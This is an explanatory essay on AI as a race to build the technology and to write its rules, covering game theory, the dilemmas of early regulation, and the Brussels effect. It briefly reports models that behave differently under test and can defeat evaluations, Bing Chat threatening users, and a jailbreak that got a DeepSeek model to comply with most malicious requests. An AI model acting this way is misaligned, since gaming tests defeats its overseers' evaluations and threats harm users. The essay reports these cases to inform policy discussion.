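# The race to AGI and the race to write its rules

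## What does it mean to call AI development a race to write the rules?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Definitions differ, and some writers prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time; in late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Journalists, executives and politicians commonly describe these companies' work as a race, or as an arms race when they have states in mind. In a newer version of this description, whoever builds the technology first will also set the rules for everyone else.

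Calling AI development a race to write the rules combines four linked claims: that companies and states are racing to build very powerful AI, that they are also racing to write its rules, that they are doing both before anyone knows what it will do, and that their haste will leave it badly governed.

1. The arrival of very powerful AI is a contest, in which competitors move faster than they would choose to if they could rely on their rivals to move slowly too.
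2. Whoever gets there first gains power that lasts.
3. The contest extends to rules, so that competitors also try to settle the laws, standards and norms that will bind the others.
4. Haste makes the deployment of AI worse governed than it would otherwise be.

Any step in this chain can fail. Two companies may race hard for a lead that disappears within months, a country with no frontier developer may write the law that others copy, and a company in a hurry may still find that customers pay for caution.

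Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) asserts nearly every step of this argument. It holds that whichever kind of government presides over the building of the strongest AI will also shape the rules for its use, that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing. Anthropic sells such models and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has a stake in the conclusion. If a close race is the danger, a long lead should allow more caution, but the argument leaves open how long that lead must be. In the article *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian describes putting that question to people in Washington. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied "the larger, the better", in which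 case no lead would ever be large enough to allow caution.

### Three contests under one word

In an August column, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists what the companies are racing for: AGI, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves its own successors), talent, the best models, or just the best test scores. These are all part of a contest between companies over products and capability. States compete for economic and military advantage, using export controls, subsidies and military procurement. Companies and states both compete for influence over the rules, a contest that the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha named the "race to AI regulation" in 2021.

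The race to build AI and the race to write its rules do not have the same leading competitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the research for some thirty governments, the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 and China 24.2%, leaving few for anyone else. The European Union is a minor competitor in building AI but a major one in regulating it, with its own code of practice for general-purpose AI.

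People who treat the contests as one tend to count an advantage in one as an advantage in all. Qian's example is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and commentators take this as a sign that it will win "the AI race". Electricity output is weak evidence about who has the best model, because industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and more electricity can't replace the advanced chips that its AI companies lack. It is no evidence about who will write the rules. A reader can accept this distinction between the contests and still doubt Qian's conclusion that America can safely slow down.

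### An arms race has no finish line

A running race ends when the runners reach the finish line, but in an arms race each side builds because the other has built, and this continues for as long as both can afford it. Britain and Germany built warships against each other from 1897 until war broke out in 1914. After the war, the victors began a new naval race, which stopped for a time only when they agreed to the Washington Naval Treaty.

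Coming second has very different consequences in a race with a finish line than in an arms race. If AI has a finish line, a competitor that arrives a week late may get nothing, so a week of extra testing could lose it the whole prize, and the temptation to gamble grows as the line gets closer. In an arms race, the runner-up keeps a smaller share and gets another turn. It loses some advantage by testing for an extra week, but may win it back. The accumulated expense and danger hurt both sides, since they can end up in the same relative position as before with far more dangerous machines. An arms race also leaves time to negotiate, which a sprint hardly allows.

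Laboratories that come second can even spend less. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, also from December 2026, uses the cycling term "drafting" for the way Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones. They train models on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt proven methods, and buy datasets a few months later for much less. The article puts Chinese models six to seven months behind and estimates that without drafting they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The evidence for the second figure is thin, as the article concedes, but if it is roughly right, a leader's advances help its rivals keep up, which looks more like an arms race than a sprint.

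People who believe the race has a finish line reply that leaders will stop losing their advantage to rivals once AI does most of the work of AI research. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, even though it rejects the word "race" for suggesting a finish line. It argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that the resulting models help build their successors until the advantage becomes "a durable lead". The belief that being first brings lasting power rests mostly on this forecast, which past gaps between competitors can neither support nor refute because this kind of progress has barely begun.

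### Two coach companies

Game theory helps explain why competitors might do something none of them wants. Suppose two coach companies run the same route. Each month, each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to take its coaches off the road for a day to inspect the brakes. Neglected brakes cost a company more in repairs than the inspection would, so a company alone on the route would inspect. But with a rival, a company that inspects can lose passengers to one that doesn't.

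The table gives one company's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other company faces the same payoffs. In the left-hand game, a company that skips an inspection wins passengers from a rival that inspects. In the right-hand game, one badly maintained coach is enough to scare passengers off the whole route.

| What the companies do | Skipping wins passengers | One bad coach ruins the route |
|---|---|---|
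| Both inspect | 3 | 3 |
| This company skips, its rival inspects | 4 | 2 |
| Both skip | 2 | 2 |
| This company inspects, its rival skips | 1 | 1 |

When skipping wins passengers, it yields one unit more than inspecting whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival inspects, 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't). So both skip and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get if both inspected. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual skipping is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Trusting the rival to inspect doesn't change this. If *p* is the chance that the rival inspects, skipping yields on average 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*, and inspecting yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Skipping therefore yields one unit more even when the rival is certain to inspect (*p* = 1).

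Changing the 4 to a 2 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained. It is now a Nash equilibrium for both companies to inspect, but also for both to skip. Skipping always yields 2 and inspecting still yields 1 + 2*p*, so a company does better to inspect if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to inspect too. A credible promise, or a look inside the other company's garage, may be enough to get both to inspect. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, such as with a fine or liability for accidents.

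Much of the argument about AI is about which of these games the developers are playing. The answer depends on how much of the harm from a disaster a developer would suffer itself and how much it expects to gain by arriving first, and two competitors may answer differently. Bengio and colleagues describe pressures of both kinds. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures, particularly if they think others are not adopting them, which is closer to the stag hunt. Both examples describe incentives, which people do not always follow.

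The table also omits injured passengers, because their injuries are an externality, a harm to others that the decision-maker ignores. If repairs were cheaper than inspections, even a company with no rival would skip the inspection and let passengers carry the risk. A carelessly deployed AI system is therefore not enough to show that a race was to blame, or that haste worsens governance, since a monopolist might have deployed it just as carelessly.

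### Four signs of a poorly governed deployment

Deployment means putting a system to use, whether inside or outside the company. An observer can look for four signs that a company has deployed a system badly.

The plainest possibility is that the developer skipped or shortened its tests. These include evaluations of dangerous capabilities and red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. Even a full set of tests is no guarantee, because models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, Bengio and colleagues report.

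Another sign is the absence of safeguards, such as refusals of harmful requests, limits on access and monitoring of use. Safeguards vary widely between models. Anthropic cites a finding by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting around a model's restrictions). The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

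A developer can also deploy a model without any outside check. Outside evaluators did test Claude Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. They included the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and the research organisation METR. But testing a model is weaker than having a veto over its release, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for anyone to validate a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

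The last sign is that no one is liable. Courts can apply existing law to AI companies, but victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice, and developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. This gap exists whether developers move slowly or quickly, so racing is to blame for it only if competition keeps it open. The same reasoning applies to the other signs, and the case against racing holds only if competition makes at least one of them worse.

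### From a model to a slogan

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that trade safety for speed. A year later the AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned that an arms race in autonomous weapons had already begun. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would become "ruler of the world". By 2018 some scholars were arguing that talk of a race was dangerous, because people who believe they are in one take fewer safety precautions.

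OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the contest between companies visible to the public, and American restrictions on chip exports to China did much the same for the contest between states. Governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the risks of AI. In 2025 the second Trump administration began removing rules that it thought slowed AI down.

The mood shifted again in 2026. In August Siegler compared the frontier to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, while noting that there was no formal agreement to slow down. The White House had proposed vetting frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for "pacing", which means developing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. He added that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead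 over authoritarian regimes allowed.

If this was a pause, it did not stop companies from releasing models for long. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, a Hindi newspaper report, counted 12 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 from the four companies since the start of the year.

### Who is competing, and how close they are

Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 65 points at the end of November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earlier that month, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. The two companies were level at about 174 on a rival index from the research group Epoch AI, according to Parekh (2026) in the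 newsletter *AI*.

Which company leads depends on what is measured. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared the previous generation of models on Epoch AI's index and found OpenAI ahead by 166 to 164 overall but behind by 164 to 167 on software. According to Epoch AI, the best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI's two-point overall lead equals roughly seven weeks of progress.

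China's best model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of up to nine months as chip controls and defences against distillation tighten. In April, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave the gap as 2.7%, but that figure compares scores rather than time, and a small difference in scores can take months to close. The gap in resources is much greater. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

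A model can also lead an index and still be some way from AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The leading American companies are weeks apart, and their nearest Chinese rivals are months behind them. People disagree about whether the United States and China are in an arms race. But if close competition erodes caution, as Anthropic fears it would between the two countries, then the American companies already put that pressure on one another, and a longer lead over China would not relieve it.

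## Why write rules before the consequences are known?

A government can change the course of a technology most easily while the technology is new, which is also when the government knows least about what the technology will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that in the early years nobody knows enough about the harms to justify controlling them, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

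Technologies become slow to control because people build their lives around them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. Engineering choices can be just as hard to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the internet, where early technical decisions persisted even as their risks emerged. AI is taking unusually little time to become hard to withdraw. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer.

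Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that the many scholars who cite it pay them little attention. He wanted societies to favour technologies whose errors are easy to find and cheap to correct, which he called corrigible. He also advised keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits that last preference poorly, because it has only a handful of developers and relies on vast data centres. But even if a government can't make the technology corrigible, it can at least try to write laws that are.

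### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, and researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

AI poses a slightly worse problem than Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge assumed that people would eventually learn a technology's consequences, and worried about how little they could do by then. But developers release new AI models so often that a careful study of one is likely to describe a system its developer has already replaced.

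The evidence is also much better for some harms than for others. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found clear evidence of harms including scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. They found partial but growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control over AI systems. Experts looking at the same evidence disagreed about whether these harms were months or decades away. The evidence on hacking had grown stronger by February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations.

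### Acting early and waiting

The best reason to write rules early is that some harms can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), anyone can copy and run them, and the developer can't recall them. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily than if the model ran on the company's own computers. If a rule is written after publication, regulators can use it to punish the developer but not to retrieve the model.

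Delay also gives an industry time to organise. Bommasani and colleagues recount how tobacco companies suppressed independent research and how oil companies misrepresented what they knew about the climate, at a time when better information might have changed policy. They add that AI companies need not have the same motives. Legislation also takes time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law was not final until the summer of 2024. A government that starts drafting only when the danger is obvious may finish too late.

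But an early rule can target the wrong thing, because its drafters have to guess which uses will matter. It can also deprive people of benefits without their ever knowing, such as when a treatment arrives a year late. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, notes that American state lawmakers introduced nearly 700 pieces of AI legislation in 2024, and argues that this volume created uncertainty for developers without necessarily making consumers safer. Mistakes in laws, like mistakes in engineering, also become harder to fix over time, because companies hire staff and design products to comply with a rule, and then they too have an interest in keeping it.

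In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans proposes a course between the two. He wants societies to run more small-scale experiments instead of pausing AI, so that harms show up while they can still be limited. This is good advice for harms that appear on a small scale first, like a tutoring program that makes pupils worse at mathematics. It helps less with harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, or that would be disastrous even once.

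### A planner who can wait

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), presents a mathematical model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In the model, the economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster strikes at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's quality, on the reasoning that a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

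A planner acting for the whole society should switch a sector to the new technology when

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the sector's gain today, which is its output with the new technology (α*Q*ₙ) minus its output with the old (*Q*ₒ). The right side is the expected loss. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. The brackets contain what the sector would lose in that case, which is everything the old technology could have produced plus the amount by which the damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's output (α). Both are totals over the whole future, discounted at the rate ρ, with the old technology improving at the rate *g*ₒ and the new one at *g*ₙ.

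Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a disaster that has an initial probability of 20% and would take 20 years to arrive on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, its probability falls from 20% to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the planner takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60.

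A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. Faster improvement makes a later disaster worse, and it puts so much of the benefit in the distant future that a few years' delay loses little in comparison. When the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because each counts only its own share of the damage. They can also adopt it in the wrong order. Pervasive AI disinformation on social media, for instance, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so the most dangerous sector could be among the first to switch. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow every sector down without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider banning the technology in high-damage sectors until a set date,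 while leaving low-damage sectors free to choose. They prove that, under their assumptions, some ban of this kind always does better than leaving firms alone, though the regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts, since nobody knows the true values of these quantities. Much also depends on the model's assumption that people learn by waiting, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if people learn mostly by using the technology, trying it in a few sectors may be better, which is close to what Gans recommends.

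A year without an AI disaster may not be good news. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. The shuttle was at least the same machine each time, whereas AI models change between generations, so a year without disaster from one generation is even weaker evidence that the next is safe.

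### What a rival does to the value of waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also has no rivals, so it can take 60 years without anyone else getting there first. The hypothetical example below shows how much this matters.

A developer has a system that is safe with probability 0.9 and disastrous with probability 0.1. A safe system is worth 100 and a disastrous one is worth −1,000. A year of testing would reveal which it is, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe system by 5%. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 on average. Testing first is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 on average, because the developer can abandon the system if the tests go badly.

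Now suppose a rival has the same kind of system and will, with probability *q*, deploy it first without testing it. If that happens, the developer gets nothing when the system is safe and suffers the full loss when it isn't, so its average payoff is −100. Waiting is now worth 85.5(1 − *q*) − 100*q*.

| Chance that the rival deploys first (*q*) | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now |
|---|---|---|
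| 0 | 85.5 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 48.4 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 11.3 | −10 |
| 0.6 | −25.8 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −62.9 | −10 |

The developer does better to wait only while *q* is below about 0.51. Above that, it does better to release a system that it expects to do more harm than good, because it thinks its rival would probably release one anyway. A higher *q* reflects a change in the developer's opinion of its rival and doesn't make the system any safer.

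This gives lawmakers a reason to act before they know the consequences. If a law made both companies test first, and both obeyed it, *q* would fall to zero, even if nobody knew in advance whether the system was safe.

The example leaves out a lot. Real tests are imperfect, unlike the ones here, so waiting would be less valuable. The developer that comes second gets nothing in the example, but a real one might keep part of the market, which would make waiting more attractive. The example also treats *q* as fixed, although the rival is presumably making the same calculation about the developer, so each side's fear of coming second can increase the other's.

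The most generous assumption is that the developer bears the whole loss from a disaster. Suppose instead that it bears only a tenth, and the public bears the rest. Deploying now is then worth 80 to the developer, and waiting is still worth 85.5 if there is no rival. Even a 6% chance that a rival will go first is enough to make the developer deploy without testing.

### How much evidence is enough?

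In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in the essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

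Casper and colleagues answered the essay in February 2025. They argue first that the existing evidence is biased, because AI companies collect much of it and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily catch a model insulting a demographic group, but they can miss subtler prejudice in how it describes the group's members. If governments will act only on proof, and companies control most of the means of obtaining it, a company can delay regulation by not looking for harms. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that written records of danger can hurt them in court.

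They distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to introduce reporting requirements sooner, since reports give governments the information they lack. They list 15 process measures, including registers of frontier models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, only one of the 15, a government institute to study AI, was in place in the United States or Britain in February 2025.

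The disagreement was narrower than it looked. Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of a report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report, published in June 2025, treats predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, on the grounds that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. It also favours whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harms, all of which resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list.

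People still disagree about when governments should forbid things. Bommasani and colleagues would base the decision mainly on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This works well for a chatbot that repeats information already in libraries. It is harder to apply to a system that acts on its own for days, because there is no older tool to compare it with.

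Casper and colleagues argue persuasively for process rules. An unnecessary report takes up some of a company's staff time, but a government that never gets a necessary one may miss a serious danger. They admit that the reports could lead to stricter laws later, and reply that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. But reports can't stop a disaster that gives no warning. If the worst harms are of that kind, governments will have to decide whether predictions justify bans, however many reports they collect.

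### How an early rule ages

On 25 November 2022 China issued rules for "deep synthesis", its regulators' term for AI that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé calls the Chinese rules a striking case of rapid obsolescence, and within a year China had brought in new ones that used the term "generative AI". He overstates the failure somewhat. The definition aged worst, but the original rules also required companies to label synthetic content, which is still sensible.

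The EU's 2021 draft rules for AI had no provisions for general-purpose models. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, with stricter rules for high-risk uses such as running critical infrastructure, managing workers or enforcing the law. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, since the same model can write a birthday poem and screen job applications.

The final text of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. The EU chose to count calculations because a developer can estimate the number before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

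Two trends have since weakened the case for that number. The first is growth in the computation used to train leading models, which Bommasani and colleagues put at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use some 60 times as much computation as those of late 2023, when negotiators agreed on the threshold. Many ordinary models would soon exceed a threshold that was meant to single out a few exceptional ones.

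The threshold can also miss models it should catch. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have increasingly come from work after initial training and from giving models more computing power while they answer. Developers have also learned to achieve the same performance with less computation. A model below the threshold may therefore be as capable as an older model above it.

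Casper and colleagues still defend such thresholds. They argue that there may be no better measure until governments can evaluate dangerous capabilities well themselves, and that an error does little harm if crossing the threshold only leads to paperwork. Their defence is weaker where crossing it triggers a ban. The AI Act lets the European Commission correct errors by changing the threshold or designating a model that falls below it. Bommasani and colleagues would want this flexibility, and they advise lawmakers to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the number.

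### Rules built for ignorance

Lawmakers who expect to be wrong can write rules that are easier to correct. One way is to decide on the response in advance without setting a date for it. An if-then rule might require a developer to add safeguards before releasing a model if tests can't rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Several AI companies have adopted policies like this for themselves. People can agree to such a rule whether they expect the danger in two years or twenty, and if it never comes, developers will have had to do little more than run the tests.

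If-then rules depend heavily on how the "if" is worded. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. A rule that required proof that a model did help would not have triggered those safeguards. If-then rules also depend on tests that detect the relevant capability, and models that recognise the tests can defeat them.

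Reporting duties are less ambitious, but they supply the facts that the other rules depend on. A law can require developers to tell a regulator about serious incidents, as airlines do, and the regulator can then look for patterns that no single company would see. Bommasani and colleagues add that existing agencies may have the powers to deal with much of what is reported. Where they don't, lawmakers can see from the reports which powers are missing.

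Review dates require officials to reconsider a rule. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses once a year. The weakness of reviews is that a rule stays in force if no one acts on the findings, which is the most likely outcome when legislators are busy or divided.

With an expiry clause, a rule instead lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. This limits how long a mistake can last, which suits a rule written before its consequences are known. Acemoglu and Lensman's dated ban also ends at a set time. In their model, waiting helps because a disaster looks less likely over time and the new technology's advantage over the old grows. Instead of setting a date, a law could end the ban once specified tests or several years of incident reports met a stated standard.

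Expiry dates have their own dangers. By the time a rule comes up for renewal, the industry may be far more powerful than when the rule was written, and it only has to block a majority for the rule to lapse. Legislators may also renew a temporary measure because nobody wants to take the blame for ending it. The US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 PATRIOT Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

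## What do governments and companies gain by writing the rules first?

A government that expects its first AI rules to become outdated may still want to publish them before anyone else does. Companies and other countries then have to respond to those rules, and once they have adapted, they have less reason to want different ones.

Smuha (2021) argues in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* that the race to build AI sets off a race to regulate it. Governments want people to use AI, but people are reluctant to use systems they don't trust. So rules that build trust may help a country compete, and a country that regulates early may gain more than one that regulates later.

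Suppose country A imposes new requirements on AI systems, and its companies learn to meet them. Exporters in country B must also meet them to sell in A, which adds a cost that their domestic rivals don't have. The exporters therefore lobby B's government to impose the same requirements on everyone. B eventually does so, and the rest of its companies have to start learning to meet requirements that A's companies already meet.

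Smuha notes that this works only if A has a large market that is open to foreign trade. A also needs companies that can use the head start. The EU has few frontier developers, so when it regulates the most capable models, the first companies to learn its rules are mostly American. This may still spread EU standards abroad, but it does little for EU industry.

Smuha's *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI* (2023), a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, interprets President Biden's executive order on AI as an attempt to establish an American position before other countries settled the matter. Biden issued the order two days before the Bletchley summit, when China had already adopted binding rules and the EU was close to doing so. The Trump administration began to undo Biden's position in January 2025. Other countries have little reason to adapt to an order that the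 next president can cancel.

### Three tests of the race to regulate

The idea that governments compete through their rules goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through local policies. If residents can compare towns and move between them, local governments learn which policies work best. Smuha asks whether countries could compete over AI rules in the same way, and whether they already do or should.

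She doubts that the conditions for it exist. Countries are free to make their own AI rules, as the theory requires. But companies also need to understand the rules of rival countries, and they struggle to without a team of specialised lawyers. Governments need to change course quickly, which is hard for the EU with its 27 member states. Companies need to be able to move cheaply, but AI companies rely on expensive infrastructure and on staff who may not get visas. Finally, the harm from lax rules has to fall mainly on the country that adopts them, but a country that exports software for meddling in foreign elections doesn't suffer the consequences.

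In 2021, Smuha found some convergence and less of a race to the bottom than many people had feared. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission that included more than 20 companies published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, relied heavily on that concept in the principles it adopted a month later. In June, the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, endorsed principles that drew on the OECD's. The idea had spread from Brussels to all the major powers within three months, probably in part because none of these texts was binding.

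Smuha is cautious about making countries' rules more alike. Common rules would stop one country from pushing others to lower their standards, but governments might agree only on the minimum that all of them could accept. Any mistake in the rules would apply everywhere, and no country would be trying an alternative. Poorer countries may also need different rules, since more of their jobs may be easy to automate. She recommends "co-opetition", in which governments agree on rules for harms that cross borders and compete over the rest. They would need a common rule for models that help hackers attack other countries, but each could decide how its schools use AI tutors.

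### The Brussels effect

Many people in Brussels concluded from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that regulating first has advantages. Companies changed their products in several countries outside the EU to comply with it, and other governments passed similar laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies apply a European rule elsewhere because it suits them, and de jure when other governments copy the rule, often after lobbying by companies that already comply.

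A company's choice depends on four amounts. Let *E* be its profit from selling a compliant product in the EU, *C* the cost of developing that product, *D* the cost of keeping a separate version for the rest of the world, and *L* the profit it would lose by selling the compliant version everywhere. The company stays in the EU if *E* is greater than *C* plus the smaller of *D* and *L*. A company that stays applies the European rule worldwide if *L* is less than *D*.

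For example, with *E* = 100, *C* = 30, *D* = 25 and *L* = 10, the company gains 60 from serving the EU if it sells one product worldwide, and 45 if it keeps two versions. If *L* rises to 40, keeping two versions is better. If *L* stays at 10 but *E* falls to 35, leaving the EU is best.

*Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* (JCMS) lists Bradford's five conditions for the effect. The first is a large market, which raises *E*. The second is inelastic demand, meaning demand that barely changes when a rule makes the product more expensive or worse, which stops *E* from shrinking. The third is a product that the company can't easily split into versions, which makes *D* large. The fourth is regulatory capacity, the expertise and power to write and enforce rules, without which companies could ignore the rule. The fifth is a rule stricter than those elsewhere,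 because otherwise companies would have nothing to change.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied these ideas to the draft AI Act and concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of it. They expected companies to follow the rules for high-risk systems outside the EU for some products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. The draft's high-risk category covered only an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so even a strong effect would not have reached most products.

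Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful point for frontier AI is that *D* depends on which stage of development a rule affects. If a rule affects an early stage, the company may have to build and maintain two systems in parallel, so *D* is large. If it affects only what users see, the company can change a setting for European users. Companies should therefore be more likely to apply risk management and cybersecurity requirements outside Europe than a rule about on-screen labels. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies might keep the labels elsewhere too, because customers could see removing them as dishonest.

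Companies can also withhold a product. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the politics of AI regulation, report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Writing in 2025, they considered a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* also predicted a limited effect, though it expected the Act to influence many systems abroad and inspire other laws. Both forecasts are compatible with some influence abroad, and a few delayed launches are not enough evidence to settle the disputed question of whether the EU can set worldwide standards by itself.

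Even if other governments copy the Act, the EU may not get what it wants. *The Brussels Side-Effect*, by Almada and Radu, argues that the Act will spread in a way that undermines the EU's ambition to export its values, because it is modelled on product safety law. A country can copy a system of product checks without adopting the European idea of fundamental rights. The countries that copy the Act may also lose out. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that the rules raise costs for local firms competing with Western ones. ITIF is a think tank partly funded by technology companies, but a small firm in Nairobi may still have to follow EU rules even though Kenyans have no vote in European Parliament elections.

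### Technical standards

Laws usually leave some of their most important words undefined. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but leaves technical standards to define those terms. A company that follows the official European standards gets a legal presumption of compliance, so the committees that write them decide much of what the law requires.

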